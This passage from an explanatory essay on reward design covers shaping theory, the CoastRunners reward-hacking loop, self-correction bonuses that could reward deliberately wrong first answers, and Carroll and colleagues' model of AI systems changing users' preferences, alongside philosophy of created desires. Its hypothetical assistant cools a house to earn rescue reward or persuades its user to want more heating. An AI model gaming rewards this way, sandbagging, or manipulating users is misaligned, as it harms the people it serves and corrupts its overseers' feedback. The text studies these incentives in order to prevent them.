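Klassen's slides give the formal proof. Let Q(s, a) be the best return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

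Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + F + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, so shaping doesn't change which action has the highest value.

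Let Φ be Ana's comfort and γ be 0.95. When the assistant switches off the heating, it receives 0.95 × (−10) − 0 = −9.5. In each of the next three hours, the house stays cold and the assistant receives 0.95 × (−10) + 10 = 0.5. When it reheats the house, it receives 10. After discounting, these amounts are −9.5, about 1.35 in total for the three hours, and about 8.15, which sum to exactly 0. The sum would also be 0 with a different delay or depth of cold, so the assistant cannot profit from the shaping reward by repeatedly cooling and reheating the house.

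A total of 0 also means that shaping gives the assistant no reason to keep Ana warm, so that reason has to come from R. If R is her comfort, the assistant keeps the house warm with or without shaping, but if R is the request reward, cycling remains the best policy, because the theorem shows that shaping does not change which policy is best under R. A developer can therefore use potential-based shaping to reward progress without adding an incentive to cause harm, but cannot use it to remove one that R already contains.

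*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any change to the rewards outside this form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the change only multiplies all rewards by a positive number or the designer assumes more about how the environment works. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies. A developer who doesn't know every house the assistant will run in has good reason to use only changes of the 1999 form.

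In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent found a loop that earned reward without deliberate shaping. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around it. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

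Unlike Ana's assistant, the boat only has to wait for its next chance to score, because the targets come back by themselves. An assistant would be in the same position in a house that got cold on its own. The game therefore shows that an agent learning by trial and error can find a loop that earns more reward than the task its designers had in mind, but not that it will do damage to create one. If the boat had instead received a potential-based reward for progress along the course, it would have gained nothing by circling, since each lap would have ended where it began.

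### Bonuses for correcting one's own answer

Even an objective with equal weights and no discounting can reward harm if the agent can act before the first measurement. The sum of changes is final comfort minus initial comfort, so an agent can raise it by lowering initial comfort. If the developer starts recording Ana's comfort at eight in the morning, an assistant that cools the house overnight earns 10 points for warming it at breakfast. A language model that receives a bonus for improving on its first answer is in a similar position because it writes that answer itself.

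Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced such a bonus in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), as part of a method called SCoRe. The model answers a mathematics or coding problem, is told that its answer might contain an error, whether or not it does, and answers again. Each answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if not. In ordinary training, the model learned to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged. Kumar and colleagues therefore added α(r₂ − r₁) to the reward for the second answer, where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the first and second answers and α = 10. The model gains an extra 10 points for correcting a wrong answer and loses 10 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

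What this does to the first answer depends on how training assigns credit. Suppose the first answer received credit for everything that followed, discounted by γ. Its return would be

r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)] = (1 − γα)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂.

For a given second answer, a wrong first answer raises this return whenever γα is greater than 1. This is the condition for a profitable cycle with D = 1, k = 1, a = α, b = 1 and c = 0. With α = 10 and no discounting, a model that answered wrongly and then correctly would earn 11 points, while one that answered correctly both times would earn 2.

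Kumar and colleagues did not assign credit in this way. According to an appendix to their paper, all the main experiments used only the immediate reward for each answer, so γ was 0. The first answer earned only r₁, and a model got no credit for making it worse to set up a later improvement. In another run reported in the appendix, with γ = 0.8 and α = 1, the model went back to leaving its first answer alone. In that run γα was 0.8, which is below the threshold. Being right twice earned 1.8, while being wrong and then right earned 1.6, so the model still had an incentive to get the first answer right.

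The method's second safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. In the first stage of training, a strict penalty keeps the first answers close to the original model's. Kumar and colleagues use it to stop the two answers from becoming near copies of each other, though it would also restrain deliberate mistakes. But the bonus applies only in the second stage, where the penalty is 10 to 25 times weaker, so the way training assigned credit was probably the more important protection.

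Kumar and colleagues' results show no sign that the model was making deliberate mistakes. On mathematics problems, first-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% in the original model to 60.0% after training, and second-answer accuracy rose from 41.4% to 64.4%. When they removed the bonus and kept the rest of the method, first answers were again 60.0% correct and second answers 62.6%, so the bonus slightly improved second answers and left first-answer accuracy unchanged. On a coding test, first-answer accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, too small a change to suggest sabotage.

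A potential-based bonus would have been safer, but it would not have favored self-correction. It would reward the first answer for its own correctness and the second for any change in correctness, so with γ = 1 the two parts of the bonus would add up to α × r₂ whatever the first answer was. On the training problems, a model could score equally well by learning to correct itself or by learning to be right the first time. Kumar and colleagues wanted it to learn correction, but potential-based shaping preserves such ties. Anyone who wants to encourage improvement for its own sake has to give up the theorem's guarantee and protect the starting point some other way.

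Later researchers have had to find such protections. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, warn that a model rewarded only for r₂ − r₁ may deliberately degrade its first answer. They could not rely on SCoRe's strict penalty, because it made training collapse in a small model that rarely changed its answers. Their method gives both answers credit for a single return,

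γr₁ + (r₂ − r₁),

in which γ sets the weight on the earlier answer and is not a discount on future reward. They use γ = 0.5. The return then simplifies to r₂ − 0.5r₁, so a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 and two right answers earn 0.5. The formula halves the reward for a bad start without removing it, which would take γ = 1.

Cho and colleagues nevertheless report better first answers with their method, while at γ = 0 they found that training often widened the gap by lowering the first score. The model's limited ability to correct itself can explain both results. Before training, when simply told to revise, it repaired only about 2.5% of its wrong answers and made about 1.4% of its right ones wrong. At γ = 0, a wrong first answer therefore earns an average reward of about 0.025 and a right one about −0.014, which slightly favors wrong answers from the outset. At γ = 0.5, a right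 first answer earns about 0.49, and a wrong one still earns 0.025. Deliberate mistakes would then earn more reward only if the model could repair about half of them. A model that already knew the right answer and made a mistake on purpose might well manage that, so this protection weakens as models become more capable.

Another approach is to hold the first answer fixed. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart. In the first stage, the model produces several revisions of the same first answer. Because they share a starting score, a revision can do better than the others only by being better code. The second stage trains both answers together and allows an extra reward for improving on the first, so the model could again gain from starting badly. *MM-ReCoder* reports that the first answers also improved during training.

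Abbasloo and Cheng instead keep rewarding a correct first answer at full weight, and they report that their model improved without losing first-answer accuracy. The model gives an answer, argues against it, rules on the argument and then gives a final answer. It earns 1 point for a correct first answer, 1 for a correct final answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling. The point for the final answer doubles if the first answer and the one proposed in the opposing argument were both wrong, because the model then has to find a new answer. A model that is right throughout earns 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4. A model that starts with a wrong answer, argues for another wrong one, rules correctly and then finds the right answer earns 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. If the bonus were any larger, a model could score more by deliberately getting its first answer wrong.

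## When the agent gains by changing what the person wants

The calculations so far have used a fixed scale for Ana's comfort, on which a cold hour is always 10 points worse than a warm one. But people judge the same event differently at different times, and an AI system can affect how they judge it. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model in which a system's actions can change the standard a person uses to score those actions.

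### A decision process with more than one reward function

Their model is the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It keeps the states and actions of an ordinary Markov decision process and adds a cognitive state, θ, for anything about a person that affects how they evaluate what the system does, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition function gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together, so one action can change the world, the person or both.

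A DR-MDP gives each transition a reward for every cognitive state θ, whereas an ordinary MDP gives each transition only one reward. The rewards in a DR-MDP may differ so much that no policy is best under all of them, and the developer then has to decide which θ to use to evaluate each step. Developers still have to decide this if they treat θ as just another part of the state, but they may be tempted to use whatever θ the person has at the time, which is risky.

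With the inaction policy as the baseline, a policy π influences the person over H steps if

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_(H−1) | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_(H−1) | inaction policy).

A policy influences a person if it changes which courses their cognitive states might follow, or how likely each course is, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy optimal under that objective influences the person.

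This definition doesn't require the agent to aim at the change. If a developer rewarded an agent purely for acting at random, and random actions happened to unsettle people, the objective would have an influence incentive. But an objective has no influence incentive if even one optimal policy leaves the person alone. The undiscounted sum of changes therefore has none, because leaving Ana alone scores the same as cycling the heating.

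### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, Bob at first dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him one or do nothing. He becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist if the system shows him one, and returns to his original outlook if it does nothing. Each version of Bob scores both actions.

| System's action | Bob's original score | Bob's score as a conspiracy theorist |
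|---|---|---|
| does nothing | 10 | −100 |
| shows a conspiracy theory | −100 | 100 |

The real-time reward objective scores each step by the cognitive state the person has when the system acts:

R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + … + R_θ_(H−1)(step H−1).

At any horizon above two steps, the best policy by this objective is to convert Bob immediately and keep him converted, even though the person living through a moment seems to be the right judge of it. If the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory at every step, his original self scores the first one at −100 and his converted self scores each later one at 100. Over H steps, the total is 100H − 200, against 10H for doing nothing. Influence earns less than inaction over two steps (0 against 20) but more over three (100 against 30), and the gap widens with each further step.

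Final reward instead scores the whole sequence using the person's last cognitive state, θ_H. This is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight. For Bob it is worse, because the original Bob's objection no longer counts toward the total. The converted Bob scores even the first conspiracy theory at 100, so influence earns 100H and beats inaction from the first step.

One might object that the numbers were chosen to produce this result. If Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his original self should score the first step far below −100, and lower still when the horizon is long. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and each self would keep changing his scores to outweigh the other's, without end. The objective has no rule for which of them should stop.

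They also show that the same table fits an AI personal trainer. When Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, she doesn't want to be nudged to exercise, but once she has energy she is glad of every nudge. The best policies are the same as in Bob's case, although many people would find the trainer's influence easier to defend. An incentive to influence someone is therefore not proof of harm, and a developer cannot distinguish the two cases by their scores alone.

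### When a long horizon guarantees influence

Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives a general condition under which real-time reward leads to influence. It applies to a finite DR-MDP with these features:

- there are exactly two cognitive states, θ_A at the start and θ_B after influence
- every action has a certain outcome
- the person reaches θ_B only if the agent takes a particular action in a state that it can get to
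- the person can never return to θ_A

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average real-time reward per step for an agent that follows policy π from state s and cognitive state θ. Write s₀ for the starting state and s_B for the state immediately after the influence. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s_B, θ_B) − max r̄(π_A, s₀, θ_A) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π_A that never bring about θ_B. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the agent can earn more per step from the changed person than it could ever average with the unchanged one, it will eventually pay to change the person.

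The proof relies on the agent reaching θ_B in a fixed number of steps and with a fixed loss. Spread over h steps, that loss approaches zero, while the agent's lead grows at least in proportion to h. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he reverts as soon as the system stops. If his conversion were permanent, the averages would be 100 and 10, and the condition would hold easily.

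The theorem doesn't limit how small the advantage can be or how long the agent has to wait. Suppose a permanently converted Bob scored each further item at only 10.1, just above the 10 that his original self gives to inaction. The first step would still leave the system 110 points behind inaction, and each later step would recover 0.1 points. The total score from influencing Bob would be higher from step 1,102 onwards, which a system that makes many recommendations a day to the same user would reach fairly soon.

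### Which training methods resemble these objectives

Developers rarely choose explicitly whose judgment to use at each step, but how they collect feedback determines it. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually take engagement as the reward, and users click according to what they want at that moment, so Carroll and colleagues liken these systems to real-time reward. They say the same of TAMER, a method in which a person scores an agent's actions as it performs them. A chatbot trained to maximise thumbs-up ratings over a whole conversation would also fit if the user rated each reply as it arrived. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticises personalised assistants for targeting the preferences they currently infer without accounting for how the user changes.

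RLHF is closer to final reward. Annotators compare responses after reading them, so if a response changes an annotator's mind, the annotator scores it after the change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why models flatter people, sound more authoritative than they should or hide information. The comparison depends on what counts as a step. If each word fragment the model produces is a step, a response is a long sequence that the annotator judges from the end. If each whole reply is a step, standard RLHF looks only one step ahead. Kanwal and Tran (2026) summarise the analysis similarly in *Constructive Alignment*: RLHF prioritises later judgments, recommender objectives prioritise immediate engagement, and learning from demonstrations prioritises early preferences.

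These matches hold only under idealised assumptions: the system can infer a person's cognitive state from what it observes, different people change in the same way under the same treatment, and training covers the range of people the system will encounter. When those assumptions fail, the learned reward mixes the judgments of many people at many moments. Carroll and colleagues expect that this mixture would still create influence incentives, but that they would be harder to predict. The person judging may also not be the person using the system. An annotator who reads a transcript of Ana's day isn't cold, and a system trained on that annotator's scores gains by influencing the annotator.

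### A warm Ana and a cold Ana

Ana's case fits the model if θ records whether she feels warm or cold. Her taste for a warm house never changes, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that passing bodily states should count as changes in a person's reward function. For example, someone who refuses a second breakfast still likes breakfast. But they point out that existing methods for learning rewards don't separate such states from preferences, so a system that learns from Ana at different moments will learn different reward functions. These can differ greatly. Kanwal and Tran review research in which hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they evaluate risk, and scarcity shifts their choices towards immediate relief.

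Suppose Ana considers an hour without heating a nuisance worth 4 points while she is warm and 10 points while she is cold. In either state, she subtracts that amount when the heat is lost and adds it when the heat returns. She scores an unchanged house at 0. As in Bob's case, these numbers are invented.

| What the assistant does | Warm Ana's score | Cold Ana's score |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the house as it is | 0 | 0 |
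| switches off the heating in a warm house | −4 | −10 |
| heats a cold house | 4 | 10 |

Under real-time reward, Ana scores switching the heat off at −4 while she is warm and reheating at 10 while she is cold. The assistant gains 6 points every two hours, and doing nothing earns 0, so cycling is the best policy at any horizon of two hours or more. This is the weighted objective of the previous section with a = 1 and b = 0.4, but here the unequal weights come from the timing of Ana's scores rather than a developer's choice. She scores the harm before she has felt it and the relief while she is still shivering.

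With final reward, Ana as she is at the end scores every step. If she ends up warm, each cycle is worth −4 + 4 = 0. If she ends up cold, the completed cycles again cancel and the last switching-off scores −10. The best possible total is therefore 0, and the assistant can get it by leaving her alone. Although final reward made matters worse for Bob, it creates no influence incentive here, because the same Ana who credits the relief also counts the harm in full.

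That protection fails if Ana doesn't know who switched off the heating, as in the original story. Both scores for switching it off then become 0. Real-time reward gives 10 points a cycle, the same as the request reward. Final reward now gives 4 points for every rescue Ana remembers if she is warm when she gives her verdict, and 10 if she is cold. Over four hours, two rescues and a warm ending score 8, while one rescue and a cold ending score 10. Over five hours, the assistant can fit in two rescues and still leave her cold, for 20. Over three hours or more, the best policy always leaves Ana cold at the end, because she scores past heating higher when she is cold.

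### The problem of the zero point

The real-time result also depends on the absolute level of cold Ana's scores, which her choices don't determine. Choices determine only the difference between two scores, as do the comparisons used in RLHF. In the table, staying cold scores 0 and heating scores 10, but −10 and 0 would fit cold Ana's choices equally well. With those scores the cycle earns −4 + 0 = −4, so the assistant does better by leaving the house warm. If cold Ana scores heating at z and staying cold at z − 10, cycling beats inaction when z is above 4. When z is above 16, an assistant with a long enough horizon earns more by making her cold and leaving her that way than by cycling.

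Carroll and colleagues give a minimal example of the same problem. A person starts in a cognitive state in which they score inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence moves them to a second state, in which they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20, and inaction moves them back. In both states the person prefers inaction by 5 points. Yet under real-time reward the best policy is to influence them at every step except the last, because all the scores are higher in the second state. Carroll and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt real-time reward, since the resulting policy goes against a judgment that the person makes in both states. Similarly, Ana doesn't want the heating switched off, whether she is warm or cold.

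The objective adds scores from different cognitive states as if they were on one scale, which philosophers including Derek Parfit have disputed. The zero point can also protect the person. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wishes he drank two, which he scores at −1. An AI system can make him anxious about dehydration. He then aims for three units but drinks two, and his anxiety lowers his daily score to −5. The system has created a need, but it gains nothing under real-time reward, because every anxious day lowers its total. The same would be true for Ana if the developer could be confident that a cold hour should score below zero.

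### Converting a person or depriving them

Showing Bob another conspiracy theory keeps him a conspiracy theorist, so the next one will also earn 100, whereas heating the house makes Ana warm, so she no longer needs rescuing from the cold. To earn the reward again, the assistant must make her cold again and take the penalty for doing so each time. Ana keeps returning to her original state, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to the cycle. The assistant also needs a horizon of only two hours.

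An assistant might be able both to change what Ana wants and to create a harm and then relieve it. Suppose it could persuade her that a healthy house needs an extra burst of heat every hour. She finds the pitch irritating and scores it at −30, but once persuaded she scores each hourly burst at 5. Over H hours, persuasion earns 5(H − 1) − 30 points. Cycling earns 6 points every two hours, using the scores in the table. The assistant has to choose one plan and stick to it.

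| Horizon | Cycling the heating | Persuading Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6 | −25 |
| 8 hours | 24 | 5 |
| 16 hours | 48 | 45 |
| 17 hours | 48 | 50 |
| One week | 504 | 805 |

The cycle is better up to 16 hours, and persuasion is better from 17. Other factors would move that boundary. Cycling does better if people resist persuasion, soon return to their old views, or tire of what they were persuaded to want. Cycling doesn't require any argument, because a cold person wants heat whatever they believe. Persuasion does better when the new belief lasts and when the action that satisfies it also reinforces it, as with Bob.

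Penalties also affect the two plans differently. If the developer deducts 6 points each time the assistant does something Ana would object to, the heating cycle never outscores inaction, however long the horizon, because the assistant incurs the penalty every round. Persuasion incurs it only once, which delays the point where it outscores inaction from the eighth hour to the ninth. A developer who found the heating cycle and fixed it with such a penalty could leave the incentive to convert Ana almost unchanged.

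### How the horizon changes the incentive

Before Carroll and colleagues, researchers disagreed about whether shortening an agent's horizon might prevent influence that takes time to pay off. Some recommended systems that look only one step ahead. Others had found examples of influence even at a horizon of one step, or argued that a longer horizon could remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by distinguishing three effects.

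Two of the effects of horizon length are familiar from Ana's and Bob's cases. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, and it gives the gains from influence more time to outweigh the initial losses. Both effects favour short horizons. The third favours long horizons, because some kinds of influence benefit the agent immediately and do their damage later, and an agent that looks only one step ahead never takes that damage into account.

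Carroll and colleagues illustrate this last effect with a recommender that can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait brings a higher immediate reward, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A system that plans only one step ahead serves clickbait whenever the user still trusts it. A system that plans further ahead and keeps replanning serves news, because it takes the later losses into account. If the system plans for a known end to the interaction, it serves news until the last step and then clickbait, because there are no later rewards to lose. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer planning horizons.

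A longer horizon would help Ana in the same way if each cold spell made her use the assistant a little less. It would help less if her patience ran out all at once. Suppose she would unplug the assistant after the tenth cold spell of the winter. An assistant that plans one day ahead might cause the tenth and be unplugged, while one that plans for the whole winter has good reason to stop at nine.

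The incentive to influence the person can also appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed cases, inaction earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points on the third and one point less on each step after that. With a horizon of one step, the agent cannot change the person's cognitive state. With a horizon of two to five steps it can, but it earns less than it would through inaction. Influence is the best policy from 6 to 15 steps, and inaction is best again from 16. A developer who tested the system at horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive at either and might wrongly conclude that there was none in between.

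Changing the horizon to remove one kind of influence can introduce another. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose developer lengthens the horizon to stop clickbait, which gives the system time to learn to make users addicted. With Ana, extending the horizon from 16 hours to 17 ends the heating cycles only because persuasion then yields more reward. Shortening it to one hour removes both incentives but also prevents the assistant from planning anything useful, such as warming the house before she gets home. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes every influence incentive. They compare six objectives besides real-time and final reward, and find that each either permits some undesirable influence or can be too cautious to be useful.

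A recommender that chooses one video at a time can still act as if it were planning ahead, and YouTube's is an example. According to Carroll and colleagues, in 2016 it chose each video by predicting how much longer the user would keep watching in that session. Such a prediction covers all the viewing that follows, including viewing of the system's own later recommendations. Each time the developer retrains the predictor on new data, it learns how much viewing the latest version of the system produces from each starting point. The system then picks the video with the highest new prediction. These are the two alternating steps of policy iteration, a standard algorithm for solving Markov decision processes. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeating the steps leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session.

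Carroll and colleagues add that the argument simplifies real recommenders, which also filter and reorder results and whose users change over time. They still suggest treating the longest period covered by the measures a recommender optimises as its effective horizon.

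## Whether satisfying a desire one has created is a benefit

Rewarding an agent for satisfying preferences rests on the assumption that people are better off when they get what they want. This is easy to accept for a desire the person already had, but if the agent also created the desire, it is less clear that the person has gained anything. Philosophers and economists argued about this long before preference-learning systems existed, and their answers lead to different scores for Ana's cold spells.

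In Plato's *Gorgias*, written around 380 BC, Socrates argues with Callicles, who thinks a happy life consists of having many desires and being able to satisfy them. Socrates asks him to imagine two men, each with jars for wine, honey, milk and other things that are hard to get. One man's jars are sound, so he fills them and stops worrying. The other man's jars leak, and he must keep filling them day and night or suffer extreme distress. Callicles prefers the leaky jars. He says a man whose jars are full lives like a stone, and a pleasant life consists in the largest possible inflow. Socrates answers that a large inflow requires a large outflow, and therefore big holes.

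Callicles measures how much is poured into a jar, while Socrates measures how much is in it. Suppose each jar holds 10 litres, and the leaky one empties every day and its owner refills it every evening. Over a week the leaky jar takes in 70 litres and the sound one, once full, takes in none, so the leaky jar does better by Callicles' measure. Anyone paid by the litre poured would therefore have a reason to make the holes bigger. By Socrates' measure, the sound jar is never worse and usually better.

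Socrates then asks whether a man with an itch, who may scratch as much as he likes, could spend his life happily scratching. Callicles says that he could. His answer is consistent, but it makes his view hard to accept. Scratching satisfies a strong desire with almost no effort, but hardly anyone would ask for an itch to scratch. Later in the dialogue, Socrates observes that the pleasure of drinking ends when the thirst does. He infers that pleasure and good must be different, since he thinks nobody can lose a good and an evil at the same moment. Even a reader who rejects that inference can accept the observation. If someone makes a man thirsty to give him the pleasure of drinking, the thirst has to be counted along with the pleasure.

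### Parfit's addictive drug

Itches and thirst are unpleasant, so these examples don't show whether satisfying a created desire would be worth anything if the desire didn't hurt. Parfit (1984) avoids this problem in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, where he imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug. From then on, the addict wakes each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if the addict cannot fulfil it within an hour. That never happens, because Parfit supplies plenty of the drug. The injections and their after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful either, and the addict spends the rest of each day as before.

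Parfit uses the case against what he calls Summative theories of self-interest. These theories add up a positive number for each fulfilled desire and a negative number for each unfulfilled one, in proportion to the desire's intensity. The addict would have preferred not to become addicted and always regrets it. But those desires may be much weaker than the morning cravings, because the only practical burden is having to carry a supply of the drug.

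Parfit gives no figures, but some invented ones show how the sum works. Suppose each morning's craving has a strength of 50, the original wish not to become an addict has a strength of 200, and the later wish for a cure has a strength of 5 a day. The first injection subtracts 200 from the total, and each day then adds 50 − 5 = 45. The total becomes positive on the fifth day and reaches 16,225 after a year, so a Summative theory implies that Parfit has greatly benefited the addict.

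He finds this implausible, and he doesn't think one has to be a hedonist to agree, since having and fulfilling these desires seems to do the addict no good. If he is right, the strength of a satisfied desire doesn't by itself measure a benefit. Ana does benefit when her house warms up again, but her benefit is the end of the cold. An objective that adds up satisfied desires by strength would count her relief and the addict's injection as the same kind of achievement.

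### Three ways of keeping the account

The simplest view counts each satisfaction as a credit, much as the sum-of-improvements objective does. The philosopher Peter Singer suggested instead, in the *New York Review of Books* in 1980, that creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit in a moral ledger and satisfying it only cancels the debit. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference and no preference are equally good, a doctrine he calls antifrustrationism. On his view, what matters about preferences is that none is frustrated, so creating and satisfying extra ones achieves nothing.

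Two cases show how these views differ. In the first, the assistant leaves Ana cold for an hour and then heats the house, satisfying a wish for heat with a strength of 10. In the second, a friend introduces her to string quartets. She comes to want to hear one, also with a strength of 10, and hears one that evening without discomfort in between.

There are two ways to count Ana's desires in the first case. She may have a single wish for heat, which goes unmet for an hour before the assistant satisfies it. Or she may have a separate wish for each hour, in which case her wish at seven to be warm at seven is never satisfied, whatever happens at eight. The table gives both counts, with a row for Parfit's Summative theories, which subtract frustrations from satisfactions.

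| View | Cold spell, counted as one wish | Cold spell, one wish per hour | New love of music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each satisfaction is a credit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Satisfactions minus frustrations | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Singer's ledger | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Antifrustrationism | 0 | −10 | 0 |

How one counts wishes matters almost as much as which view one holds. If Ana has only one wish, Singer's ledger balances after four cold hours just as it does after one, and neither his view nor Fehige's gives a reason to object to the cycle. Counting hour by hour better reflects what she wants, because she wants to be warm now and later heat cannot give her that.

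The table also assumes that Ana has no wish for heat while the house is warm, but as earlier sections said, she prefers warmth all the time and just has no reason to ask for it then. If we count that preference in every hour on every view, two warm hours score 20 on the credit view and the cold spell scores only 10. Subtracting frustrations lowers the cold spell's score to 0. So even the credit view favours the cycle only when the count leaves out wishes that are already satisfied, as a record of requests does.

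Singer's ledger and antifrustrationism give the same totals once every wish has been met or has failed, but they can differ before then. Suppose Ana wants to hear a quartet next month. The ledger has a debit from the day she forms the wish, while on Fehige's view nothing bad has happened unless she misses the concert. An agent could exploit the ledger if its developer rewarded it for cancelling debits without penalizing it for creating them, and it would again earn 10 points per cycle.

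Under both views, help can still be a benefit. If the boiler fails by itself, Ana has an unmet wish that nobody chose to give her, and an assistant that heats the house spares her 10 points of frustration for every hour it saves. The assistant loses credit only when the alternative was for her never to have had the unmet wish.

### Extinguishing desires and manufacturing them

The zeros in the music column come from ignoring new satisfactions, but most people think a friend who teaches them to love music has given them something. If only frustration counts, the friend has taken a risk for no gain. Suppose Ana has a 90% chance of being able to satisfy her new desire and a 10% chance of not being able to. On Fehige's view, the expected value of teaching her is −1. If satisfactions count too, it is 9 − 1 = 8. An antifrustrationist would have to advise the friend not to teach her unless there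 were some other reason to.

There may well be other reasons, because Fehige compares a satisfied preference with no preference other things being equal, and in real life they seldom are. Music might relieve Ana's boredom or give her something to share with friends, and those desires may already exist. This reply explains some of the value of learning to love music, but only its value as a means of meeting other desires. It doesn't explain why a new interest would benefit someone who was neither bored nor lonely.

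It also follows that removing a desire is as good as satisfying it. When Ana is cold, she loses 10 points an hour until the house warms up or she stops minding the cold. An assistant that gave her a pill to stop her minding would do just as well as one that turned on the heating. This conclusion is easier to accept for pain. Parfit mentions drugs that leave a patient's sensations as they were but stop the patient disliking them, and says we would regard them as effective analgesics. The conclusion is harder to accept for a desire that gives a person something to live for. Applied to a whole life, antifrustrationism implies that a life with a thousand satisfied desires and one frustrated desire is worse than no life, other things being equal. Callicles' complaint about living like a stone has some force here.

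Counting new satisfactions as benefits creates the opposite difficulty, because it gives people and machines a reason to create desires. The best desires to create would be strong, frequent and easy to satisfy, which describes Parfit's drug and Socrates' itch better than a love of string quartets. If frequent satisfactions continue long enough, their total can outweigh almost anything. Parfit compares fifty years of extremely high quality with an unlimited number of years that are barely worth living and contain a few small pleasures each day. If a day of the first life is worth 1,000 points and a day of the second is worth 1, the second life overtakes the first after 50,000 years. Parfit doesn't believe the second life would be better for him, which is another reason he rejects Summative theories.

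Counting frustrations as well as satisfactions doesn't remove this reason to manufacture desires. The addict has almost no frustrated desires, and within a week the satisfied ones outweigh them. Anyone who wants to count satisfying a desire for music as a benefit, but not satisfying a desire for the drug, therefore needs a way to distinguish the two kinds of desire.

### Preferences about a life as a whole

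Parfit answers by appealing to global preferences, which are about some part of a person's life considered as a whole, or about the whole life. Wanting an injection this morning is a local desire. Global theories count only global preferences, and the addict would prefer not to become addicted and later would prefer to stop. The morning cravings don't count separately, because the addict has already considered them in forming the global preference.

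Ana's preferences work in the same way. If she were asked to choose between a winter of steady warmth and one of cold spells with prompt relief, she would presumably pick steady warmth, and she would give the same answer after living through either winter. The urgent wishes the assistant satisfied during the winter of cold spells could not outweigh that preference, however many there were.

Music is less straightforward, because Ana's preference depends on what happens to her. If she learns to love quartets, she will be glad she did, and if she never hears one, she won't miss them. Parfit discusses a similar case, in which he can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and would regret neither choice. A theory based only on the preferences he ended up with would imply that each evening was better than the other. He therefore compares how strong his preferences would be in each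 case. If he would be mildly glad of the party and very glad of the play, the evening with the play is better for him. By the same test, Ana benefits from learning to love music if she would be very glad of it but only mildly content without it. Global preferences therefore distinguish the music from the cold spells however we count Ana's wishes, which no view in the table did when the cold spell counted as one wish.

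But an agent that can shape global preferences can exploit this test. Suppose Parfit's drug had a second ingredient that made people delighted to be addicts. The person would have a weak preference against the injection beforehand and a very strong one in favour of it afterwards. If we go by the stronger preference, the person should have the injection. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that makes a happy person abandon their career, goals and the people they love, but increases their lifetime satisfaction. The paper argues that taking the pill could still be worse for someone who would rather honour their present attachments.

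One way to block such cases is to reject any change the person opposes beforehand. That rules out the drug and the pill, and it allows the quartets, since Ana had nothing against them. But it also rules out the trainer who nudges Diana off the couch, and a parent who insists on piano lessons that a child hates at first and later treasures. Any version of the global theory needs a rule for when later approval may override an earlier objection, and the examples alone don't provide one.

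We can't simply ignore desires that people wish they didn't have. *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2006) favours something like this. It points out that addicts often wish they didn't crave another hit, and suggests that these second-order preferences may override the craving or at least compete strongly with it. Parfit rejects the stricter version, in which unwanted desires count for nothing. A person in great pain intensely wants to be out of that state, and would also prefer not to have that desire, because without it the state would not be painful. If the desire doesn't count, great pain isn't bad for them, which is absurd. Ana's wish for heat in a cold house wouldn't count either, so she would have no reason to complain.

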